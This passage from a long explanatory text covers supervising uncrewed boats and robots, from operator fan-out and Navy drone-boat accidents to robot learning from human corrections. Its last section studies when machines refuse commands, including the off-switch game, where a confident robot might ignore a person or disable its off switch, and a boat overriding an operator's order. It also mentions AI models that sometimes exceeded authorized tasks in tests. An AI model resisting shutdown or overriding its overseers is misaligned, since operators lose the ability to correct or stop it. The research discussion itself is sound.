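The formula uses averages, as if the boats took turns needing help, but real boats can need help at the same time. Suppose the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around 90 and 15 seconds (with exponential distributions), and a boat that needs help waits until the operator is free. The standard queueing model for one repairer and several machines predicts that, with seven boats, a boat in need will find the operator busy about three times in four and will wait 24 seconds on average. Yet the operator will be idle for almost a fifth of the shift, so a manager who looked only at workload might conclude that there was room for an eighth boat.

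Even this model assumes that the boats get into trouble independently. A fog bank or a GPS jammer could affect all seven at once. If each boat still takes 15 seconds, the last one waits 90 seconds before the operator looks at it. At 8 knots, it travels 370 meters in that time. Each interaction is also likely to take longer than usual, because the operator is switching among seven unfamiliar problems.

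*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a more optimistic result. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the order in which a person dealt with the robots greatly affected how fast they covered the ground, and the largest useful team was always at least as big as fan-out predicted. However, the paper is about maximizing the work done. A surveying robot that waits for help loses only time, but a patrol boat that waits may let an intruder through or drift into the channel.

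An authority could instead plan its staffing around the worst minute it is prepared to accept. Suppose an operator must start helping a boat within 30 seconds of its call, and each boat takes 15 seconds to help. One operator can then start on three boats in time, at 0, 15 and 30 seconds. If all seven boats could call at once, the authority needs three operators within reach, even if one is enough on an ordinary night. It could need fewer if each boat can put itself in a safe state and wait there.

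### A boat that pulled away from its tow

Two accidents in California in the summer of 2025 tested these ideas with real boats. The first happened on June 23 in Channel Islands Harbor, as support boats towed uncrewed ones out to sea for a Navy test. One uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat towing it, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

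Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints a fuller account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The boat was a 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which can run by itself or by remote control. Its engine was in neutral, and its autonomy software, from the defense contractor L3Harris, was supposed to stay off until the boat was well out to sea. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock on the autonomy mode. Once the mode was on, the boat tried to stay 80 meters away from everything around it, including the towboat it was tied to.

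A control barrier function shows why a rule like this is dangerous for a boat under tow. If the margin is 80 meters and the rope is 20 meters long, *h* is −60, so the boat is already in violation when the software starts. With α at 0.1 per second, the filter would require the boat to open the gap at 6 meters per second or more. The rope prevents this, so the boat would keep pulling. The L3Harris software may have used a different formula, but its rule was wrong for a boat under tow, even though it was sensible for open water. JPL lists towed equipment among the special circumstances its own hazard-avoidance software must account for.

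Command failed in two ways. A single mistaken message could remove the lock, and the captain, who was closest to the danger, could not take control of the boat. If the captain could not see which mode the boat was in, observability failed too. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, which suggests that the investigators also saw failures of both command and observability.

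A shortage of staff doesn't seem to have caused the accident. An operator was on the dock and every towboat had a captain, and an extra operator would have helped only with a working stop command. When the uncrewed boat turned back toward the man in the water, another captain put his own vessel between them while a third boat picked the man up, which prevented a worse outcome. The episode lasted about three minutes.

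### A stalled boat in another boat's path

The second accident happened a few weeks later, during another Navy test off the California coast. One uncrewed boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix its software, another ran into its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as probably a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the moving one as probably a GARC, made by its rival BlackSea.

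Software failed on the first boat, and it stalled. The second boat should have avoided it, since a stationary boat in open water is a basic test of collision avoidance. The second boat's failure could have come from poor detection, bad planning, or an order that never got through, and the video doesn't show which. A person with direct knowledge of the two accidents told Reuters that both involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software.

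The evidence also points to a failure of observability between the boats. If they had shared a world model that included each boat's condition, the stall should have appeared in it at once, and the moving boat could have planned a new route. In CARACaS, a change in a boat's health is one of the events that trigger replanning. This is easier to arrange when one team supplies the software for every boat than when rival companies build the boats.

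Command failed in that nobody stopped the moving boat in time. Staffing is harder to judge. Officials were busy with one boat when another became dangerous, a situation the fan-out formula doesn't account for, but the reports don't say whether the same people were supervising both. Their load would have been lighter under a simple rule that when any boat in the group stops unexpectedly, the others automatically hold position or stay well clear until a person releases them.

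After the second accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, Reuters reported. The Navy kept buying and using both kinds of boat.

### Boats in service by late 2026

The Navy now uses uncrewed boats outside tests. According to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026), a Navy task force in the Middle East was operating uncrewed Corsair boats by June 2026, and one of them helped rescue two soldiers whose helicopter went down near Oman. In the Philippine exercise, Army boats went ahead of a supply ship for the last six miles into port, steering themselves and sending what they observed to soldiers on land. The job resembled the escort on the James River twelve years earlier.

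In July, a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned ship during a large exercise in the Pacific, while a second GARC filmed the strike. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) notes that the unit includes the Navy's first robotics warfare specialists, an enlisted job created for this kind of work.

The Navy is also adding larger uncrewed vessels. It had about four medium ones in April 2026 and expected more than 30 by 2030. In September it ordered 30, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*. Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that one had left on its first deployment by the end of October.

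None of these events shows one person commanding a large swarm. The closest recent parallel to the Chesapeake demonstration took place off Pingtung, Taiwan, where Hivemind, a program made by the American company Shield AI, directed two types of boat at once. The boats planned their own routes from radar, cameras and ship-tracking signals, found an object worth investigating, and guided another ship away from the area. This was Hivemind's first swarming test on water, according to TechRadar's *Hivemind AI software carries out first on-water 'swarming test' in Taiwan mission*, but CARACaS had already coordinated boats of different types on the Chesapeake in 2016. TechRadar doesn't report how many people supervised the Taiwanese boats or how often they stepped in, which would be the best evidence of progress since then.

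### Giving orders to a whole fleet

The Pentagon is trying to put one operator in charge of many kinds of vehicle at once. In January 2026, it opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which is supposed to coordinate vehicles not designed to work together. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that companies compete in rounds of increasing difficulty and drop out if they fail one. On November 19, the department announced that the program had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

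The operator would give orders by voice, text or touch. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, the Defense Innovation Unit asks for software that accepts plain language expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A harbor operator might say, "Keep everyone away from the fuel dock until six, don't enter the ferry channel, and if you can't do both, stay out of the channel." The last part sets the priority. Without it, the software would have to guess which instruction mattered more.

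A language model can turn such a sentence into instructions for machines. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that at least two of the teams selected for the contest planned to use OpenAI software. Two of the sources said the software would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions and would not operate the drones or choose targets.

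Software that only translates the operator's orders can still change what the swarm does. If the operator says "keep the launch away from the ferry" and the software records "keep away from the launch and the ferry", every boat may follow the wrong order. The operator should therefore see the order in a fixed form before it goes out, with the area, limits, end time and priorities listed separately. Checking the order takes a few seconds, and for an urgent one like "all boats stop", a single button is faster and harder to misunderstand.

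Researchers are testing a similar division of labor on robots that inspect ships' hulls. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning for Applications to Ship Hull* (2025), a language model helps people specify the task, and a separate mission manager carries it out using a behavior tree, a branching set of conditions and actions. This arrangement is attractive because engineers can check the tree before the mission, but not every sentence an operator might say. The results are preliminary and come from simulations and lake-like waters.

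Speech alone may not let one person command many more boats. Olsen and Wood found that when a person controls several robots, giving commands takes up a minor part of the time spent on each one. If the operator spends 15 seconds on each robot, 2 of them giving the command, and speech halves those 2 seconds, then fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, rises from 7 to about 7.4. The operator still has to notice which boat needs help and work out what to do.

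Broader orders could make a bigger difference because the operator would need to give fewer of them. If the harbor boats could run for five minutes on one order, and each interaction took 30 seconds, the formula would give 11 boats. But a goal with several constraints can take longer to think through, and if each interaction took a minute, the number would fall to six.

The contest's evaluators are testing the software live, and one criterion is whether it reduces the operator's workload. The department plans to publish the results after the contest. They will be more useful if they also report how long each vehicle waited when several needed help at once, because those cases matter most and an average workload would be a poor measure of them.

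## Robotic manipulation with an operator

A robot that handles objects has to put its hand in the right place, grip firmly enough and notice when something slips. A distant operator can help with some of these steps but is too slow for others. In 2013, Matthew Johnson and his colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) used Coactive Design to divide up one such job, in which a humanoid robot had to connect a hose.

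### The hose task

The job was part of the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest that DARPA held as the first stage of a competition to develop robots for disasters. Each team controlled a simulated Atlas, a humanoid with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. In one task, the robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris. In another, it had to get into a car, drive and get out. In the hose task, it had to pick up a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Each team attempted five versions of every task and had 30 minutes for each. The versions differed in details such as the positions of objects, which DARPA did not reveal beforehand.

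The remote operator relied entirely on the robot's sensor data. To encourage autonomous solutions, DARPA imposed a delay of at least 500 milliseconds on the link and rewarded teams for sending less data. The IHMC team accepted a penalty for sending extra data so that the operator could help. The penalty was small, since the team ranked fourth among the top nine on DARPA's measure of data saved.

Johnson's team filled in an interdependence table for picking up the hose and found that the steps needed very different divisions of work between robot and operator. The robot had to balance on its own. According to the team's final report, IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017), the control software sent new commands to the joints 200 times a second. It would send 100 of them during a half-second delay, so an operator could do almost nothing about a stumble. The team therefore put a lot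 of its effort into making the walking software reliable.

By contrast, a person could easily find the hose in a video image, and the team thought that recognition software would never do so as reliably. The team had only nine months to prepare, so it left recognition to the operator and wrote no software for it.

Either the robot or the operator could position the hand for the grasp, but neither did it perfectly. The team therefore supported both methods and combinations of them. For example, the operator could correct the hose's location while the robot worked out how to reach it. The operator had to check the grip because the robot could not.

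### A virtual hose and a virtual arm

The operator could not check the grip through the robot's camera because the robot's hand covered the hose as it reached down to the table. The team therefore used the robot's sensor data to build a three-dimensional model of the scene, which the operator could view from any angle. To reduce the data sent, the software drew the hose in finer detail than the walls and transmitted only what had changed. Johnson and colleagues report that the operator changed the viewpoint an average of 34 times per hose run. Of the commands given through the two views, 87% came through the model rather than the camera.

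The operator then dragged a virtual hose into the model and lined it up with the sensor data to show the robot where the real hose was. As the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the operator saw the virtual hose slide away from the image of the real one and could drag it back to correct the error. Operators made 34 of these corrections in the five runs. Johnson and colleagues think they could easily have failed the task if they had ignored the drift.

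Moving the arm was harder, because it had six joints and the operator could not easily picture which positions it could reach. The operator dragged a virtual hand to the desired spot, and the software calculated the joint angles that would put the real hand there. Before anything moved, the software drew the whole arm in that pose, in green if the arm could reach it and in red if it could not. In *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition*, John Carff, the team's main operator in later stages, said that some other teams' software would only let them say "move here". His own software let him check the path for collisions first.

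In the hose runs, the operator used the virtual arm for 99% of all arm commands. For the other 1%, the operator commanded individual joints directly, which is the slowest and most awkward way to move an arm, but three of the five runs would have failed without it. A rarely used control can still be essential, which is a reason to keep a direct method of override even when a better method handles nearly everything.

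### Automating the grasp

The hose task was limited enough that the team considered automating all of it, and they tried to automate grasping and lifting. An operator performed the sequence successfully while the software recorded each command as a script. The robot could then repeat the sequence by itself.

In the first version, the robot played the script from beginning to end and often failed. It could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and automatic playback had removed the operator's chance to check.

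The second version played the script one step at a time and showed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now spot a bad grip in advance, but the only remedy was to abandon the script and record a new one. The robot misplaced its hand too often for this to be practical.

In the third version, each command appeared on the screen as though the operator had just created it. The operator could approve it, change it, skip it, or go back and repeat an earlier one. The team recorded the movements relative to the object instead of the room, so if the operator moved the virtual hose five centimeters to the left, the scripted movements shifted by the same amount.

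Only the third version worked well enough to use. The first lacked observability, and the second supplied observability and predictability but not directability. The second version would have met a requirement that "the operator shall be able to monitor automated grasping", even though nobody could fix the failures the operator saw.

The operators ran 50 scripts over the five hose runs and let half of the scripts play without intervening. In an average run, they paused nine times to check progress and corrected seven scripted actions. Eight scripts still failed at their tasks, and the operators recovered from all eight failures by trying again, adjusting something or using another approach.

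These recoveries mattered because a script worked 84% of the time, even with the operators' corrections. A run that needed ten scripts in a row, with independent failures and no recovery, would have about a 17% chance of finishing (0.84¹⁰). With recovery allowed, the team scored 19 out of 20 points on the hose task. The one lost point came from a run in which the robot fell and ended up under the table. Two other runs earned full points even though the hose came unscrewed from the spigot in one and the operator's interface crashed in the other.

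### What first place proves

The team won the contest with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 and MIT third with 34. The top two teams' robots each fell 12 times, so steadiness alone does not explain the win. This fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that their system was good at recovering from trouble.

But a competition can't isolate the effect of a design method, because the teams differed in many other ways. IHMC had substantial software for walking robots before the contest began. It also trained its operators hard. Anyone on the team could try out as an operator, but had to earn full points reliably and qualify again whenever the software changed. Operators practiced with a heavier hose connector, a lower table, and the valve and spigot swapped. Boston Engineering (2022) reports that evaluators of the competition's later stages linked success to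 training, technique, and simulating actions before carrying them out.

TRACLabs, which finished fourth with 30 points, kept its operator in the loop as much as possible, as the winners did. The IHMC team scored worst at driving, with 13 of 20 points. It had written software for autonomous driving but didn't finish it in time, so its operators steered with the arrow keys. Most of the lost points came from getting into the car and preparing to drive, so the score is weak evidence about either way of steering.

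A fair test of the editable scripts or the virtual arm would have the same operators use the same robot with and without them. The scripting case comes closest, since one team tried three versions on one task. But Johnson and colleagues give no success rates for the first two, so readers can't calculate how much the third improved on them.

### Real robots fall harder

DARPA moved the competition to physical robots in late 2013. The IHMC team came second and got full points for connecting a real fire hose, which it had managed only once in its laboratory. Its robot fell during the valve task. The operators knew the robot had a weak knee but forgot to make it stand up straight before walking, and the knee gave way.

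The 2015 finals were much harder. The robots carried their own power and had one hour for eight tasks, such as driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. DARPA degraded the link to their operators for much of the run. Of the 23 teams that competed, 19 scored points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Only three completed all eight tasks in time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

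IHMC's robot was one of the three, but only on its second attempt. On the first day it fell off some cinder blocks because the operators had not selected the posture it needed for a steep step down. It then fell on the stairs, and IHMC attributes that fall to rushing, a programming bug and probably damage from the first fall. The next day the team went slowly, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and took second place. A co-pilot sat beside the operator and called out reminders from a checklist based on mistakes made in practice.

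Other teams had similar trouble. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations of what went wrong. Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. No robot was fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. Usually the operator pointed out an object in an image, and the software refined its location, planned the movement and kept the robot balanced. More autonomous robots did not consistently rank higher. The Robot Report notes that the fourth-placed team had nine people controlling its robot in different tasks, while MIT, with a very autonomous design, finished lower.

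Atkeson and colleagues, who competed themselves, had expected the robots to be the weak point, but came to believe that operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures, and that better interfaces were the cheapest way to improve results. They suggested that the best interface might be "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button", but they also found that operators across the teams wanted to switch quickly among several levels of control, from the speed of one joint to the choice of a whole task. IHMC's three rescued hose runs support the operators' view, because a two-button interface would prevent many slips but would also remove the joint control that saved those runs.

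A stop command is more useful if the robot can also trigger it itself. Atkeson's team wrote software that detected when the robot was starting to push itself over and froze it while it could still stand. This gave the remote operator enough time to correct the problem, and the robot never fell in the finals. Freezing suits a robot standing on both feet but not one halfway through a stride.

Small differences from laboratory conditions also caused problems for the robots. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. Engineers had written the robots' behaviors for particular objects, so an operator had to adjust for any differences.

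### Robots that learn from images and instructions

By 2025, many researchers were using a different kind of control software, the vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by the company Physical Intelligence. Given an instruction like "make me an espresso", the model writes out the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates commands for the arms at 50 per second. The operator doesn't have to place a virtual cup in a virtual kitchen. A robot running the model made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

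These robots still make mistakes, and an operator can correct them at several levels, the broadest of which is language. A person who tells a robot to "grab the mug" and gets no useful response might try "pick up the white cup". *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) tries to automate this kind of help by rewording the robot's instructions, for example with a different verb or description of the object, while keeping the meaning.

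Verbal instructions are less useful for the last few millimeters of a movement, so *Assistron* (2026) combines them with a joystick. The robot follows the verbal instruction for large movements, such as reaching toward a bottle. When its hand is close to an object and the model is about to move the gripper, the system prompts the user to help. The user then adjusts the arm's motion with the joystick and takes over the gripper. The system checks for both conditions because a robot may pass near many objects that it isn't going to touch, and prompting the user each time would be tiring.

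An operator can also take full control of a robot, from nearby or remotely. *HELP* (2026) splits the work between two people. A floor operator watches several robots, resets them after each attempt, and can press a key on a portable keyboard to call a remote teleoperator, who takes control of the robot. A separate program can also alert the teleoperator when it predicts that a robot needs help. Because the teleoperator's only job is controlling robots, the movements tend to be skillful and consistent, and nobody loses time walking between robots.

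A drawback of this arrangement, which Bainbridge would recognize, is that the person who takes control has just arrived, while the floor operator has watched the robot for hours and knows how it usually behaves. If the notification reads only "robot 7 needs help," the teleoperator has to work out whether the robot has dropped a part or is about to. A replay of the last few seconds, or a brief explanation from the floor operator, would help.

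### How corrections become training data

IHMC's operators helped the robot finish its current task, and each correction could be saved in a script for later. With a learned model, a correction can change how the robot behaves in general.

Engineers usually begin by training the robot's model on demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task by remote control. Good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the robot learns little from them about recovering from mistakes. The robot then tries the task while a person watches and takes over when it is going wrong. The system records the camera images and the person's actions, and the engineers train the model to act as the person did in similar situations.

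Amin and colleagues argue that corrections alone are unlikely to fix everything. Taking over interrupts the robot, even experts vary in quality, and a person who steps in to prevent failures does not teach the robot to work faster. So the researchers also train the robot on its own attempts, good and bad.

To tell these apart, they train a second model to estimate how many steps the robot still needs to finish. Let *V* be minus that number. The advantage of a stretch of *N* steps is then

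*A* = *V*(after) − *V*(before) − *N*.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 500 steps left. If it has an estimated 440 left after 50 steps, the advantage is −440 + 500 − 50 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the original estimate. If a sleeve slips instead and the estimate rises to 520, the advantage is −520 + 500 − 50 = −70. The system labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" if it does not. The robot trains on both kinds of action and their labels. When deployed, it receives the "positive" label as part of its instructions, which steers it toward the better actions.

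Amin and colleagues do not apply this test to human corrections. They label every correction positive, assuming that experts always correct well, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does the same for humanoid robots in shops. This assumption conflicts with Amin and colleagues' own remark that experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections. If a teleoperator takes over and fumbles the shirt, the robot learns the fumble as an example of good folding.

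*BEE* (2026) learns which parts of people's corrections are consistent. When people help a robot insert a plug, for example, they may all line it up with the socket in the same way but approach from different heights. *BEE* would hold the robot closely to the alignment and leave it freer to find its own approach. In tests it succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods given the same amount of new data. It also needed the least human intervention on all three of its real-world tasks.

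The reason for a correction can also be unclear. If someone lifts the robot's hand higher over a table, they might be avoiding a tall glass or applying a general rule about tables. *OopsieRecover* (2026) has people add a note in words. A model that understands images and language then proposes several explanations, and the system keeps those that fit all the available corrections without being too narrow or too permissive. In real-world tests with only five to eight corrections per task, robots achieved 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. Some of what the system learned also applied to new objects and scenes.

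### Success with and without corrections

When a robot improves after human corrections, the cause may be the corrections or just more practice. Amin and colleagues roughly halved the failure rate on their hardest tasks, but their method combined both. They also improved T-shirt folding without corrections. Over two rounds, each of 300 attempts, the number of shirts folded per hour rose by 50%, and the success rate passed 90% after the first round. Box assembly output doubled after two rounds, each with 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. They did not test the same task with and without corrections, so the results cannot show how much the corrections added.

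*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the stages more clearly. Its two-armed robots learned five tasks: arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The researchers tested each version of the software 120 times per task, on two robots that had not supplied training data, and allowed nobody to intervene.

| Training so far | What people supplied at this stage | Average success |
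|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Complete examples of the task | 36.3% |
| Corrections added | Takeovers when a robot was going wrong | 81.0% |
| Robots' own experience added | A verdict of success or failure, and a reset after each attempt | 97.3% |

Corrections accounted for the largest jump in success, although the robots also got more training at that stage. But as the number of robots grew, success leveled off for charging and packing phones and fell for assembling stools. The study suggests that people may have been unable to watch and correct so many robots, the same limit that fan-out describes for boats.

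In the last stage, the robots learned without any new corrections. When one failed, the system took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The robots then practiced those moments more often. If one robot jammed a charger against the edge of the box, it could learn from another that had slid the charger in from the same position. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% when the system picked successful examples at random.

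*Learning While Deploying* (2026) found that a fleet can also keep using corrections. It combined human interventions with autonomous attempts by 16 two-armed robots and reached 95% average success across eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The two results cannot show which approach is better because the tasks were different.

Another way to judge progress is the intervention rate, which *UniIntervene* (2026) defines as the share of the robot's steps that a person controlled. In tests with a robot arm on five real tasks, its method cut human interventions by 57% compared with an earlier method, while average success rose by 8.6%. These interventions happened during training, so the figure doesn't predict how often a fully trained robot will need help at work.

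The intervention rate also leaves out the effort of watching. If a person watches a robot for an hour and steers it for three minutes, the rate is 5%, but the job still takes an hour of that person's time. A method that halves the steering but not the watching hardly changes the number of people required. A buyer would need to know how long operators can safely look away to estimate that number.

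### Is the operator's job shrinking?

People have less to do on tasks the robots have practiced. Suppose 96 robots each pack a phone every two and a half minutes without a break, or about 2,300 phones an hour together. After the correction stage, 79.2% of attempts at this task succeeded. At that rate, about 480 attempts an hour would fail, and the fleet would need eight people if each failure took one minute to fix. After the robots learned from their own experience, 98.3% of attempts succeeded, which would leave about 39 failures an hour, less than one person's work.

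In the fleet study, people no longer showed the robots how to move, but they still judged whether each attempt had succeeded and set out the objects again. With 96 robots running, something went wrong about every 22 minutes. The system restarted failed software automatically while the other robots kept working, but people had to repair physical damage, such as a broken arm.

Having a person take over may make results worse on routine work. Six human teleoperators did the same five tasks, and the trained robots beat them by an average of 16.7 percentage points. A factory that had a person control the robot for every phone would pack fewer phones correctly. However, the comparison covers whole tasks and does not show whether people or the trained robots are better at rescuing an attempt that has already gone wrong, which is when a factory would call for help.

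Operators of robots that run learned models also have less ability to predict and correct movements than the hose team had. IHMC's operator could see where the arm was about to go, change one step of a script, and know that the other steps would stay the same. A learned model produces its movements in short chunks, so it has no complete path to display. Its written next step helps, but "pick up the coffee cup" does not show where the gripper will close. Training on a correction can also change other movements unintentionally. In the fleet study, training on the experience of only eight robots made the software worse at assembling stools and packing phones. A buyer could therefore require the supplier to repeat a fixed set of tests before sending any update to working robots, and to keep the previous version ready.

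The robots also earned their high scores on jobs they had practiced many times. A fleet that packs the same phone all year can get that much practice, and its operators will increasingly work as inspectors and mechanics. A robot sent into a damaged building may get one attempt at a valve that nobody has seen before. Its operator would still benefit from being able to preview the arm's motion, edit the next step, and control each joint directly.

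## Whether a machine should ever refuse a command

An operator who can preview and edit a robot's next movement still needs the robot to carry out the edited command. But a machine that can receive commands need not obey all of them. The harbor boat already discards some orders it receives, such as expired ones and ones from people with no authority over it. A harder case is an unexpired, genuine order from an authorized person that the boat's software predicts will hurt somebody.

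Refusing an order takes more ability than missing it. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) separate understanding what a speaker wants from agreeing to do it. A boat that refuses to come alongside the pier because a swimmer is in the way has understood the order and rejected it, while a boat with a dead radio never received it.

### The off-switch game

The most important command for a machine to obey is the command to stop. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving, because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looked for conditions under which a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

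In their game, a robot is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to the person it works for. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. When the action is good, the person allows it, and the robot achieves as much as if it had acted at once. When the action is bad, the person switches the robot off, and the result is zero instead of a loss. If *U* is the value of the action and E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then

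E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

Suppose the harbor boat finds a dinghy and could tow it to the dock. The boat's software assigns a probability of 0.6 to the dinghy being adrift, in which case towing it is worth +10. Otherwise its owner is asleep in it, and towing it is worth −10. Towing it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Asking an operator who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the operator forbids the tow if the owner is aboard.

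### When the person makes mistakes

Real operators sometimes forbid a good tow or allow a bad one. Either mistake lowers the payoff by 10, so asking is worth 6 − 10*e* if the operator errs at rate *e*. The table compares this boat with one that is 99% sure the dinghy is adrift.

| | Boat is 60% sure | Boat is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9.8 |
| Ask an operator who never errs | 6 | 9.9 |
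| Ask an operator who errs at rate *e* | 6 − 10*e* | 9.9 − 10*e* |
| Asking beats acting if | *e* < 0.4 | *e* < 0.01 |

In this example, a good tow gains as much as a bad one loses, so the limit on *e* equals the boat's chance of being wrong. Asking the operator improves the boat's results only if the operator errs less often than the boat does.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that uncertainty will keep very capable machines under control. As a machine gets better at predicting what people want, the highest error rate at which it will still defer to a supervisor falls toward zero. Few people could meet a limit of 1%, given that Mackworth's watchers missed a quarter of the signals on a dial. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider it irresponsible for a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone to show the child a big red off switch. But by the same arithmetic, the car could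 also ignore an adult once it was confident enough in its own judgment.

When the stakes are high, even a very confident machine has reason to ask before acting. If the harm from towing an occupied dinghy were 500 instead of 10, a boat that is 99% sure should ask any operator who errs less than about a third of the time. This works only if the machine assigns some probability to the disaster. A boat that assigns zero probability to the dinghy being occupied will calculate no benefit from asking.

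Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, with a formula in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows the action is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)),

where a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If *β* is 5, the person wrongly forbids an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, but one worth 50 less than 0.01% of the time. This suits someone who has time to think. It doesn't suit the driver in Tempe, who was looking down when the stakes were highest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers the formula unrealistic, and works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The idea that the robot must weigh its own uncertainty against the person's mistakes survives.

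Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine permanently unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the action is worth only from the person's decision. If it could learn this another way, it might have a reason to disable the off switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

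### A machine that is wrongly confident

The 99% in the example is the boat's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose that dinghies to which the boat gives a 99% chance of being adrift are really adrift only 60% of the time, and that the operator errs 10% of the time. The boat calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and asking 8.9, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking 5, but the boat couldn't detect the mistake from its own calculation.

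Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that uses a series of orders to infer what a person wants, then does whatever best fits that inference, even if it differs from the latest order. They proved that if the robot has an accurate model of people, the best robot of this kind does better on average than one that obeys every order, unless the person always gives the best possible order. Complete obedience therefore limits the robot to doing only as well as the person's orders allow.

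The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the harbor boat's software accounts for fuel, time and collision risk, but not noise. At two in the morning, the operator orders the boat to go the long way around houseboats where people are sleeping. No weighting of fuel, time and collision risk makes that route the best one, so the software treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with such gaps obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the robot that simply followed orders.

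Milli and colleagues also devised a way for a robot to detect when its model of a person's preferences is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether each would make sense under any preferences it can represent. If too many would not, it treats its model as incomplete and continues to obey. In their simulations, this helped the robots with incomplete models and did no harm to the others. But the simulated people had randomly generated preferences and made mistakes in a regular pattern, so the results can't show how often the check would work with a harbor operator. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

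Other researchers want machines to accept correction even when the machines are confident. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called this disposition corrigibility. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that team tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it wouldn't resist being switched off, but could at best make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent robot has no reason to disable its switch or to keep it working. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in which a machine may learn the wrong lesson from interruptions. If an operator keeps stopping the boat near the north pier, for example, the boat might learn to avoid the pier. They showed that some learning methods still arrive at the behavior they would have learned without interruptions, as long as there are limits on how often people interrupt.

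Corrigibility would be most valuable in a capable machine that is sure it is right, which is where the off-switch game gives the least protection. In recent tests, AI models have mostly stayed within the tasks people authorized but have sometimes gone beyond them, so designers can't take corrigibility for granted.

### Guide dogs and robots that say no

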